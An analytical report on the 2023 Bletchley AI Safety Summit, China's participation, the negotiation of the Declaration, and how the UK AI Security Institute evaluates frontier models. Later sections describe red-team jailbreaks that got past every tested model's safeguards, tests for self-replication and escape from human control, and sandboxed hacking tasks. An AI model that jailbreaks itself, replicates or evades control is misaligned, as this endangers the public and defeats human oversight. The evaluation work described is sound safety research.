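The security objections were weaker. Jonathan Berry, the AI minister, said that the government would discuss safety with China but would not share innovations "with anybody but our allies", according to City AM's *UK minister*. That distinction was reasonable for a meeting where delegates discussed risks and then published their conclusions. Neither Reuters nor Henshall reported a leak, though a successful one might never become public. Technical work would have been more dangerous, because a test that shows how a model could help to make a weapon may also teach people how to make one. That was a good reason to be cautious about joint testing with China, but not to exclude Wu from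 a conference.

An invitation could also give respectability to a government that uses AI against its own people. Sihao Huang, an Oxford researcher, told Henshall that China was doing advanced research on computer vision and using it for surveillance at home, somewhat contrary to the values in the international agreements it signs. The Declaration did not change that. Britain could reply that it was trying to prevent shared disasters, not endorse China's conduct, but that reply is convincing only if the talks produce something useful.

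It is unclear how much the invitation strained Britain's relations with its allies. An undated news digest, Sumability's *China expected at UK AI summit despite pushback from allies*, reports resistance from Japan, the United States and the EU, and China Daily blamed Washington for the limits on China's role. Neither is a strong source. Whether or not they objected, the allies attended, and the testing statement names every member of the G7. Several G7 leaders stayed away, but when Chatham House noted their expected absence before the summit, it did not link it to China.

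*What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, published by GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, reported before the summit that some experts feared delegates would argue more, or speak less freely, with Chinese officials present. They suggested that smaller side meetings could help. The summit's second day served much the same purpose.

The main argument for inviting China was that no government, whatever its politics, gains from a terrorist with a new virus or an AI system that nobody can switch off. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative pointed out to Henshall that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 despite terrible relations. Drexel was doubtful. American diplomats had told him that whenever they tried to separate a common problem such as climate change from the wider rivalry, China used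 it as a bargaining chip. He also thought that talking about safety might only give China time to catch up.

Chinese leaders have since made many statements that support Trager's side. By October 2024 Li Qiang and the foreign minister, Wang Yi, had called for measures to stop people losing control of AI, and the Communist Party had put oversight of AI safety into its long-term plans, according to *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024). In February 2025 China founded its own AI safety institute, CnAISDA. Its leaders include Yao and Yi Zeng, and Yao has warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American research group that wants to stop the development of superhuman AI, was looking for encouraging statements, and such statements do not themselves limit what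 Chinese companies may build.

Britain deserves only a small part of the credit for this change. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, traces CnAISDA to Chinese scientists who began to worry about AI safety in the late 2010s. It treats Bletchley as one of several international events that brought senior Chinese experts into the discussion.

Clifford made a narrower claim about timing. He said that in late 2023 China felt far behind and American chip controls seemed to be working, so Beijing had reason to talk. By March 2024 Chinese confidence was returning, and he doubted that Britain could have got even the Declaration if it had held the summit that May. If he was right, Sunak's speed in holding the summit mattered more than his ability to persuade. China did attend the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, though sending a delegation is easier than agreeing a text.

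### British and Chinese contact after Bletchley

The hosts in Seoul kept the British format. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* reports that they invited China to the ministers' meeting but not to the leaders' session, which Sunak co-chaired. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI as participants, as at Bletchley, but Alibaba and Tencent had been the more important guests there because they build models.

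The fullest argument for going further came from Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment in October 2024, as David Lammy, foreign secretary in the new Labour government, began a visit to Beijing and Shanghai. Singer called the invitation to Bletchley "politically challenging but ultimately correct" and urged Lammy to build on it. He took three proposals from a joint statement by Chinese and Western scientists:

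1. Governments should agree how their AI safety authorities would contact one another in an emergency, and what minimum preparations each should make.
2. They should set levels of risk beyond which nobody may go on developing or releasing a model.
3. They should pay for independent research into ways of checking developers' own safety tests.

Singer chose these proposals because they would probably not make Chinese AI more powerful or reveal what British experts knew. He wanted the government to vet any technical exchange for those risks, and he ruled out cooperation on subjects such as chatbot content, where Chinese law requires answers to reflect "core socialist values". The first proposal seems the most realistic, since two governments can exchange telephone numbers without trusting each other much. The second would require both governments to limit their own companies, which Britain had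 not done. Singer's article came out as the visit started, so it is not evidence of what Lammy raised.

Contact between scientists is easier to trace. The group that first met at Ditchley held its fifth session in London, co-hosted by an Oxford institute. Its members called on governments to recognise AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. Clifford said that Bletchley had encouraged such unofficial talks, which diplomats call "track two", and had created relationships that would not otherwise exist. This is plausible, but the Ditchley meeting took place before the summit and was the scientists' own initiative.

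Official contact is much harder to trace, and it is unclear whether the two governments have a regular channel on AI safety. In June 2026, *China-UK cooperation vital in ensuring the AI era puts people first* (Liu, 2026) was still making the general case for working together. On 8 September, Xi and Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, had their first publicly known conversation, by telephone. Xi named technology as a field for cooperation, along with education, healthcare and finance. Burnham raised Hong Kong, human rights, domestic security and the war in Ukraine, according to Reuters' *Xi tells UK's Burnham they have more common interests than differences* (2026). Xi's reference to technology could include AI safety, but it could as easily mean trade.

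Washington and Beijing now have less need of an intermediary. After Donald Trump visited Xi in May 2026, the two countries agreed to hold their own dialogue on AI (Fortune, 2026). China has also set up an international organisation for AI cooperation, while Britain has joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure AI supply chains. Burnham still wants Britain to be an "honest broker" for a global agreement, according to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026). He faces the same problem Sunak did in 2023. He needs both powers, as Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out, and Britain is now visibly aligned with the United States.

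## Negotiating the Bletchley Declaration

Negotiations on the Declaration were over by the time ministers arrived at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023. British officials had circulated a draft by mid-October, and the EU had a "final version" a week before the summit. Britain published the text on the opening day (James and Suleiman, 2023, *Britain publishes 'Bletchley Declaration' on AI safety*).

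### The drafting in October 2023

TIME credits Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative, with leading the negotiations. Clifford told ChinaTalk that he worked on the summit for only ten weeks and began with a fairly narrow idea of what Britain wanted on AI and what it could offer in return. He learned that governments and companies were also thinking about the rest of their dealings with Britain. Some technology companies, for example, disliked the Online Safety Bill, which ministers were pursuing at the same time.

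The best evidence of what officials discussed comes from a leaked draft dated 16 October and accompanying papers, which Milligan and Deutsch (2023) quoted in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*. British officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October. The European Commission wanted a continuing process for cooperation on frontier AI safety and an approach in line with the EU's AI legislation. Britain wanted follow-up meetings every six months and proposed the scientific report in a separate paper.

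Officials seem to have met their deadline. A document of 25 October titled "Final version of the communiqué" appears in the register of EU papers, under the Austrian Parliament's *Commission's intention to coordinate the Member States’ positions* (2023). Two days later, the member states' representatives in Brussels put the text to a written vote. The Council of the European Union's *Written procedure to approve the negotiations and endorse the communiqué* (2023) gave each government until 5 p.m. on 30 October to answer yes or no. Governments could add a statement, but the form left no room for amendments. Every delegation voted yes, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2023).

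This procedure probably explains much of the hurry, though no official has been quoted as saying so. The EU needs several days to approve even a text with no legal force. Before the Seoul summit of 21 and 22 May 2024, the Commission asked for approval on 8 May, according to the Council of the European Union's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024). If Britain had left the wording to ministers at Bletchley, the EU could hardly have agreed it on the first morning. An early agreement also protected Sunak from the embarrassment of a failed summit. Ciaran Martin, who attended the first day, wrote for the Blavatnik School of Government that the word "summit" makes Europeans think of exhausted leaders arguing over a text until four in the morning, and that Bletchley was more of a conference. TIME's statement that countries signed after "an intense two days of deliberations"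 is therefore wrong about the Declaration.

It is unclear when China accepted the wording. On 26 October, a day after the EU had its final version, Sunak and Dowden still could not confirm that Chinese officials would come. Either Beijing had approved the text without promising to attend, or Britain was calling the text final before one of the two most important governments had agreed to it.

The record also does not show who wrote the first draft, what the US and China asked for, or which government wanted each change, and the EU restricted access to its copy of the final version. But comparing the leaked passages with the published text clearly shows several of the changes.

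| Subject | Draft of 16 October and related papers | Text published on 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design and use of AI | AI "must be" safe | AI "should be" safe |
| Worst outcomes | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" from the "most dangerous capabilities" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the "most significant capabilities" |
| Loss of control | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
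| Developers' responsibility | "potentially dangerous" capabilities | "potentially harmful" systems |
| Measuring models | "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |

Most of these changes made the text milder. The word "dangerous" occurs four times in the leaked passages and nowhere in the Declaration. It remained in the UK government's press release, which describes frontier capabilities as "potentially dangerous" where the Declaration has "potentially harmful".

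The change on loss of control matters most. The draft described a system that tries to gain influence at people's expense. The published phrase covers that and also a program that merely misunderstands its instructions. Any government that thought power-seeking machines too speculative might have asked for the change, and Britain's own discussion paper called the risk of catastrophic loss of control hotly disputed. There is no good reason to single out China or the EU as the source. *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it's a solid start* (Meyer, 2023) reports that the Commission wanted the text to cover loss of control, and that several Chinese academics at the summit had signed a statement calling for stricter measures than the Declaration contains.

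### What the ten paragraphs contain

The governments began the declaration with AI's opportunities. They affirmed that AI should be safe, "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". They noted that it was already used in housing, employment, education, health and justice, and listed uses they hoped for, including food security, clean energy and the protection of biodiversity. They also linked AI to the Sustainable Development Goals, the United Nations' targets for reducing poverty and protecting the environment. This opening matched the summit's fifth objective, using AI for good, and made the text easier to accept for governments that cared more about getting the technology than restraining it.

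The third paragraph deals with everyday harms. The governments listed human rights, fairness, accountability, bias, privacy and data protection among the matters that need attention, and mentioned deceptive content. They called all of these issues "critically important" and urgent. This went further than the British scope paper, which had left such harms to other forums. Meyer described the list as broad strokes, but thought it acknowledged many people's worries about AI's immediate effects. However, the governments promised no action in this paragraph. They welcomed other people's efforts and "the recognition that" these issues need attention, so a country that did nothing about bias would not contradict the text.

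The fourth paragraph is the core of the Declaration. It defines frontier AI broadly enough that a program that can only design toxic molecules might count. The governments named misuse and loss of control as sources of "substantial risks", partly because nobody fully understands what these models can do. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about models that make disinformation worse.

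The next sentence, on "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", covers both attacks and accidents, so governments did not have to agree which was more likely. It also leaves "catastrophic" undefined. A commenter in *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the text does not mention an AI takeover or human extinction, and graded the wording "maybe B+". That seems fair from someone who wanted a stronger warning. Still, the United States and China had both endorsed a text acknowledging the possibility of catastrophe, which few governments had discussed in public a year earlier.

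In the fifth paragraph the governments described what they would do together, and in the sixth they said that companies, civil society and academia must also play a part. Both paragraphs contain careful compromises.

The declaration's seventh paragraph assigns some responsibility for safety to everyone who builds or uses AI, but "a particularly strong responsibility" to developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems. The governments named testing and evaluation as ways to meet it, and encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and reduce harmful capabilities. The text does not mention outside testing or testing before release, which only the smaller group of countries and companies took up on the second day.

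The declaration's eighth paragraph sets out an agenda in two parts. First, governments would work largely together to identify the risks they share and build a common scientific understanding of them, which they would update as models improve. Second, each government would develop policies suited to those risks, and could do so separately from the others. This second part mentions more openness from companies, ways to evaluate models, tools for testing and more expertise inside government.

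To support this work, governments promised in the ninth paragraph to back "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". They did not name its members, give it a budget or say who would set it up. The network was to include "existing and new" collaboration, which could cover almost any joint research that a participating country was already doing.

The declaration's tenth and last paragraph promises further talks but does not commit the governments to a timetable, saying only that they "look forward to meeting again in 2024". Britain had wanted a meeting every six months. It got something close to that for the first year through agreements made outside the declaration. South Korea agreed to co-host a small virtual summit within six months, and France agreed to host the next in-person summit a year later.

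### The compromises in the wording

The Bletchley Declaration says that countries "should consider the importance of" rules that are "pro-innovation and proportionate". Britain almost certainly proposed "pro-innovation", since the term was in the title of its March white paper, but no published record shows who suggested it. The phrase gave Sunak an international text that seemed to support his decision not to legislate. But it asked countries only to consider such an approach, and each could decide what was proportionate.

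The next sentence seems to balance it by allowing countries to sort AI systems into classes of risk, "where appropriate", according to their "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". This probably served the EU, which was about to do so in its AI Act and whose Commission had asked for an approach that fitted EU law. It would also have suited China and the United States, which did not want to adopt somebody else's rules. A mention of "common principles and codes of conduct" probably refers to the G7's work, although the text does not name the G7.

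The Bletchley Declaration names no outside process or organisation except the UN, which it mentions only for its development goals. Instead, it refers five times, in slightly different words, to existing forums and other initiatives. This vague wording may have helped because China was outside the G7 and the OECD, and Western governments would not have wanted to endorse Xi's new initiative. Each government could take "existing international fora" to mean the ones it preferred. Britain, which was starting a new series of meetings, added "future international AI Safety Summits" to the end of one of these references.

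In the Declaration, the governments welcomed policies that "could help developing countries strengthen AI capacity building", meaning their skills, institutions and computing resources, and that could narrow the digital divide. China's Wu Zhaohui had asked at the summit for developing countries to have more say, so the passage suited China. But Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were also there and had a more direct interest in it. The Declaration commits no money to this. Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners separately announced £80 million for AI work in Africa, according to the UK government's summary of the summit.

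"Appropriate" occurs nine times in the UK government's published text of the declaration, including once in "context-appropriate". Its most significant use concerns the risks of frontier AI, which governments promised to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on. They promised unconditionally to study the risks, but each government could decide whether to act on them.

### What the verbs mean

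The Council of the European Union classed the Declaration as a "non-binding instrument". A government that ignored it would break no law, and no court could hear a complaint. The Declaration's verbs still show how much political weight governments meant to give each sentence.

When governments *affirm* something in the Declaration, they state a shared view. When they *welcome*, *note* or *recognise* it, they acknowledge it without saying what they will do. They *encourage* others to act, mainly developers, who are free to refuse. The strongest verb, *resolve*, expresses a shared intention, and a government that later did the opposite could expect criticism from the rest. The governments used it four times: to work together on safe AI, to increase their cooperation on frontier risks, to support the research network and to keep up a global dialogue. All four are promises to cooperate or talk,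 and none would restrict a model or a company.

Treaties usually state that countries "shall" do something. The Declaration does not use that word, or "commit" or "agree". Ministers nevertheless told both Houses on 9 November that it had "committed countries to further collaborate" on understanding the risks, according to the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). This reading is generous but not absurd, since a resolution to cooperate is a kind of political commitment.

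The omissions are easier to judge, because each would have made the promises easier to check:

- **Thresholds.** The governments set no level of capability or computing power at which a developer must stop or a government must step in.
- **Deadlines.** The only date for future action is 2024, for the next meeting.
- **Reporting.** No government has to tell the others what it has done.
- **Enforcement.** Nothing happens to a country or company that ignores the text.
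- **A secretariat.** There is no permanent staff to keep records, chase governments or prepare the next summit, so each host has to organise its own.

Participants did discuss some tougher ideas, but left them for later summits.

Critics quickly noticed how little the governments had promised. *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian foreign affairs think tank, called the outcome a "jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes". Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, in comments published by the University of Oxford (2023), described the Declaration as an agreement to go on meeting and discussing AI risks. Clifford replied "I think that's fair" when ChinaTalk's Jordan Schneider suggested that getting countries to call a new technology important had been fairly easy, and that agreeing limits on it would be much harder.

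Defenders of the Declaration mostly pointed to the countries that had agreed to it. Bradley's *When Rishi met Elon* quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who called it a major achievement to get China and the United States to "co-sign a statement on frontier AI risks", given the political difficulties on both sides. The forum commenter who gave the wording a B+ also thought more highly of the list of countries. Meyer expected little more from a first attempt at a compromise between rivals with different legal systems.

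The two judgements are compatible. The text requires very little of anyone, which is probably why so many governments could accept it within about two weeks. Clifford hoped that words agreed while China was willing to talk would still be useful when relations became more difficult. The text's practical value was as a reference point, because a diplomat could later remind Chinese or American officials that their government had accepted the possibility of catastrophic harm, although neither government had promised to do anything about it.

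### Who agreed the Declaration

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed the Declaration in 2023. They were:

- **Africa:** Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda
- **The Americas:** Brazil, Canada, Chile and the United States
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea
- **Europe:** France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom
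- **The Middle East:** Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates

Six of these countries belong to the EU. The other 21 member states were not listed individually, although their governments approved the text in the Brussels vote. Russia did not take part.

The number of signatories has caused confusion because the published list has 29 entries, one of which is the EU. TIME wrote of 29 nations, and RNZ's *A.I safety commitment signed by 29 countries, NZ not present at summit* (2023) counted 29 countries plus the EU. The British press release undercounted by including the EU among the 28. *Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration at AI Safety Summit*, by Australia's science minister, Husic, correctly puts Australia alongside "the EU and 27 countries".

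New Zealand, which had not been at the summit, joined the Declaration on 23 October 2024. In *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*, its technology minister, Judith Collins, called the Declaration an important international agreement. The total since then has been 29 countries and the EU.

Sunak said that every nation at the summit had "signed" the declaration, and most newspapers used the same word. The published version lists the countries "represented" but has no signatures, and EU documents refer to an endorsement. "Agreed" is more accurate, although the difference has no legal consequence because the declaration is not binding.

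### The rival announcements

Other governments and organisations also made AI announcements that autumn. Xi had launched his Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before the summit opened. In the days around the summit, the G7 and the EU agreed the principles and voluntary code of conduct from the Hiroshima process, according to Kreab's *EU Insight, 3 November 2023* (2023). The Carnegie Endowment noted that the UN appointed its panel of experts on AI governance and that the Frontier Model Forum named its first director. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had created the forum to share safety information.

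The G7 code weakened Britain's claim to lead on standards for companies. The code was meant to guide developers' conduct, while the Declaration includes only one paragraph encouraging them. But Britain could say that it had brought China and several large developing countries into the discussion, which the G7 had not done.

China's initiative, which Wu promoted at Bletchley, challenged Britain's claim to speak for the wider world. The UK government politely acknowledged it without endorsing it, listing it in the chair's summary with South Korea's proposal for a digital order and the African Union's planned AI strategy. The initiative drew little attention away from the summit that week, but it gave Beijing a separate framework to return to afterwards.

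The American announcements were the most awkward for Sunak. Biden signed his executive order on Monday 30 October, two days before the summit opened. The order allowed the federal government to set security standards and privacy protections for new AI tools, according to Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023). On Wednesday, Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, told the summit that the United States would set up its own AI safety institute. Only the week before, Sunak had announced what he called the world's first. Raimondo called for cooperation but added that "we will compete as nations". Kamala Harris gave her speech in London instead of at Bletchley to get more press attention, and her team was pleased with the result.

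Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the United States had "definitely cut across the summit" and called the timing insensitive. An academic quoted by the University of Oxford thought the executive order had done much more than the summit for human rights and fairness. GZERO Media (2023) suggested the order could be a problem for Sunak, who needed a success before the election.

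Officials on both sides denied any quarrel. A British official told Bloomberg that the US government had mentioned its plan for an institute months earlier, and that the two governments had timed the announcement to coincide with the summit. An American official said they had worked closely together. Both had good reason to play down a disagreement, but Sunak publicly welcomed the American institute, and Meyer saw no reason why anyone had to lose if the two institutes planned to cooperate.

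Martin went further and argued that the summit had pushed the United States into acting, which in "a more optimistic country" would have been a source of quiet pride. The timing gives him some support, since Washington clearly chose that week for its institute and governments often finish their plans when a deadline approaches. But the summit could have affected the timing of the American measures without causing them, and Martin offers no evidence that Biden would otherwise have done less.

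Britain's AI industry attracted $4.4 billion of investment in 2022, less than a third of China's total and under a tenth of America's, according to Stanford University figures cited by Bloomberg. Sunak went to Washington in June to seek Biden's backing before announcing the summit, but Biden did not attend. Giorgia Meloni of Italy was the only G7 head of government besides Sunak who did. The EU expected to finish its AI law within weeks, while Britain had no plans for one in the coming session of Parliament.

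Britain could therefore claim to have led the diplomacy, but hardly the regulation. At his closing press conference, Sunak said instead that governments had to understand what the models could do before regulating them, and that Britain was ahead of any other country in building the tools to find out. He cited the money he was putting into the new Institute as evidence.

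## Building the AI Safety Institute, 2023 to 2026

The Institute that Sunak cited at his closing press conference had existed for months as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial £100 million to spend. In June 2023 ministers appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair it. He stayed on when Sunak made it a permanent body in November, and was still the chair in May 2026.

Hogarth had been an early investor in Anthropic, one of the companies whose models his staff would test. He told The New York Times that he sold his stake after taking the job, a decision he called "expensive". Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to nearly $900 billion by May 2026. The sale dealt with the most obvious conflict of interest, but a wider difficulty remained because many of the people who know enough to test these models learned it at the companies that build them.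 According to the AI Security Institute's website, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and its senior scientists came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's founding document for the institute, repeated Sunak's argument that only governments could test for threats to national security. It added that developers' own tests met no common standard of quality or consistency. Sunak's argument is the better reason for government testing. An independent charity could in principle set a common standard, but neither a charity nor a company knows from secret intelligence which step in making a weapon usually defeats the people who try. A tester with that knowledge can check whether a chatbot helps with that step.

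### Money and staff

The Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so its spending is hard to separate from the department's. In its accounts for 2025–26, DSIT (2026) reported total spending of £15.5 billion, but its spending chart has no separate item for the Institute. The clearest official figure is the £240 million the Institute received in the 2025 spending review, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported. DSIT counts this as part of its research budget for the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30.

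An even split would come to £60 million a year, about 0.4 per cent of what the whole department spent in 2025–26. Ministers have set aside up to £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies. The New York Times put the government's total funding of the Institute at £360 million. That is £20 million more than the first £100 million and the new £240 million combined, so it presumably includes other money. On any of these figures, the budget is small for a government department but large for this kind of work. The American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, roughly an eighth of the British average.

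Some of the money goes to outside researchers. In July 2025 the Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for research into making AI systems behave as their designers intend. The UK government listed Canadian bodies among the partners, so some of that sum may come from outside Britain.

In its 2026 annual report, DSIT said the Institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 models. The New York Times put the number of employees at roughly 100, which probably excludes policy and operations staff. In May 2024, when the Institute was six months old, the House of Commons technology committee praised its "impressive and growing" team, according to Research Professional News.

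### Hiring outside the normal rules

British civil servants normally get their jobs through open competition, partly to stop ministers and managers from giving posts to friends, but this takes time. AI companies often get a new employee from application to first day in a week, according to *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) by the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring. The Commission also describes how the Institute asked for help with slow hiring in 2024.

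The law already allowed exceptions where the needs of the civil service justified them. The Commission and the Institute added a pilot scheme of "Class Approvals", which let the Institute hire a small number of people without asking permission for each one, within limits the Commission had set in advance. The limits covered the type of job and the selection process, which had to include technical and behavioural interviews. The Institute reported back regularly, and the Commission allowed it more exceptions as confidence grew. The Commission also publishes the names of the more senior people hired this way. Its *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) includes a head of testing, appointed for 24 months, and a head of alignment, both from April 2025.

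The Commission regards the pilot as a success and has extended it to other organisations. The Commission is judging its own idea, but the safeguards look reasonable, and the Institute hired the specialists it wanted. The disadvantage is turnover, because someone on a two-year appointment may leave just as they have learned to compare one generation of models with the next.

Pay is a bigger obstacle than speed. Staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, which is generous by civil service standards, but many of them turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. Some described the job to The New York Times as a "tour of duty". The Institute's 2026 advertisement for a new director, *Director AISI*, listed a salary of £100,000 to £162,500, so a new director could earn less than the best-paid engineers.

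### Changes at the top

The first director was Oliver Ilott, a civil servant who had worked in the prime minister's private office. He and Leung signed the Institute's first annual review, *Our First Year*. In August 2025 Ilott became DSIT's interim director general for AI, according to Civil Service World's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, took over as interim director. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025) wrote that he had joined only a few months earlier. He was still interim director in May 2026.

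By September 2026 the director was Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI in Downing Street. At the end of November he and Nate Burnikell signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as the Institute's two directors. Leung had meanwhile given up her full-time posts for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would become vice-chair and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford University.

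The Institute therefore changed its director twice in little more than a year, and the person who had done most to build its technical side no longer worked there full-time. Hogarth and the research leaders provided some continuity, but in September 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that a meeting it had requested in July was still unconfirmed almost two months later.

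### How an evaluation works

Testers begin an evaluation by choosing a harm serious enough to concern the state, such as a break-in to a company's network, and working out which abilities an attacker would need. For the danger that an AI system might copy itself and escape human control, the AI Security Institute tests skills that such a system would need first, along with simplified versions of AI research and self-replication. Progress on these parts gives some warning before a model can do the whole thing.

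For chemistry and biology, the Institute uses two sets of questions on general knowledge, the design of experiments and laboratory techniques. It keeps the questions private because, if they were online, they could end up in a model's training data, and the model might then recite an answer it could not have worked out. For hacking, the Institute grades tasks by the experience a person would need. An apprentice-level task suits somebody with less than a year in the field, and an expert-level task usually takes more than ten years' experience.

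The testers then run the model. A language model by itself only produces text, so for a hacking task they connect it to software that carries out its commands and returns the results. If one attempt fails, the model can then try something else. Testers also decide what else to give it, such as internet access, and how much computing power it may use before they stop it.

A separate "red team", led by Xander Davies, attacks the safeguards that make a chatbot refuse dangerous requests, which include its training and filters. These need testing because a model may be able to explain how to make a poison even if it normally refuses. Davies and his colleagues recently took about six hours to get hacking advice out of what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. They look especially for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safety rules in general, not just for one question.

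The fourth step is to set a human baseline against which to compare a model's score. Experts with doctorates averaged 48 per cent on the chemistry questions and 38 per cent on the biology ones, according to the AI Security Institute, so a model that gets half the biology answers right has done better than the average expert. For longer tasks, the baseline can be the time a skilled person would need. Neither measure is perfect, since someone can answer questions about growing a virus and still fail to grow one in the laboratory.

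Finally, the Institute tells the company about weaknesses in its safeguards, so that the company can fix them, and tells national security agencies about emerging threats. It publishes only part of its results. This is sensible, because a full account of a successful attack would help the next attacker, but outsiders often have to take the Institute's conclusions on trust.

### Inspect

The Institute runs evaluations on Inspect, software that it wrote and released free of charge in May 2024 for anyone to use or change. A test in Inspect has three main parts:

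- **The dataset** holds the tasks, usually with the right answers.
- **The solver** is the procedure for getting the model to attempt them. It can be a single question, or a loop in which the model uses tools again and again until it finishes or reaches a limit.
- **The scorer** marks the result, either by comparing it with the right answer or by asking another model to grade it.

In a simple hacking test, for example, the dataset might describe a computer with a secret string hidden on it. The solver gives the model a command line inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment meant to prevent damage to anything outside. The scorer checks whether the model returned the string. Inspect logs each attempt, so a researcher can see whether the model misunderstood the task, ran out of time or came close. The researcher can repeat the test on another company's model by changing little more than the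 model's name.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several other countries' institutes and independent testers, including some in the United States, use Inspect. They think it could become the industry's standard tool, which would make testing cheaper for new firms and give Britain a lasting influence on how others test models. Although the software is public, users can keep dangerous test questions in a private dataset. Two teams using Inspect can still get different scores for the same model, because each chooses its own prompts, tools and limits.

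### Findings from 2025 and 2026

The Institute compiled two years of results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025 (AI Security Institute, *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, 2025). Computer Weekly reported that models by then completed about half of the apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from under a tenth two years earlier. In 2025 they began to complete some expert-level tasks. The length of hacking task that a model could finish without human direction was doubling every eight months. In ordinary software work, models succeeded at more than 40 per cent of tasks that take a person an hour, up from under 5 per cent in late 2023. In biology they had passed the experts' average in 2024 and kept improving, with chemistry close behind.

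The red team found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested, but the time it took to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. This delay would deter casual criminals more than patient ones. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Leung described the report as "the most robust public evidence from a government body so far" on the speed of AI progress. The claim is narrower than it sounds, because few governments had published anything comparable, but the figures do make Clifford's November 2023 warning about the next models look justified.

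The Institute's best-known evaluation was its April 2026 test of Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. In the same period it tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI on the 32-step attack on a corporate network. Completing a long attack is much harder than completing 32 separate exercises. A hacker with a 95 per cent chance of success at each step, and no second attempts, would complete all 32 less than one time in five. With a 99 per cent chance at each step, the hacker would succeed nearly three times in four. A model that finishes the attack must therefore be either very reliable or good at recovering from its mistakes, which matters more to a criminal than a high score on short puzzles. However, the Institute used a test network, and a real company may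 have staff who notice an intruder and block their access.

A company can keep a model like Mythos to itself, but another developer may soon release something similar. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, so its maker cannot withdraw it or stop users from removing its safeguards. The AI Security Institute compared the hacking skills of leading open and closed models and found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

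This may be the Institute's most useful result for ministers, because it suggests how long they have to prepare. If a closed model learns to break into hospital networks, hospitals may have about half a year before anyone can download a model that does the same. The estimate applies only to hacking, and it would change if Chinese developers lost access to chips or stopped publishing their models. The Institute can also run the test without any company's permission, which matters because no Chinese developer joined the testing promise made at Bletchley.

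The persuasion study appeared in *Science* in December 2025. The Institute's researchers and their academic partners had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political questions with 19 models. The study covered more than 700 issues. The researchers asked people how far they agreed with a statement before and after the conversation, and compared any changes in their answers with those of people who had no conversation.

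Tailoring arguments to each person and using bigger models both had fairly small effects on persuasion, though many people had expected them to matter more. Extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27 per cent more so. The most effective method was to pack the conversation with facts and evidence. However, the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The participants were paid to keep talking, so a campaign might struggle to get the same attention from voters. But the study is strong evidence about what works once someone is listening, and it suggests that a group without the largest models could still build a persuasive one.

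### What the tests can miss

It is much easier to show that a model can do something than that it can't. One successful break-in proves the ability, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the skill or that the testers wrote a poor prompt, gave it the wrong tools or stopped it too soon.

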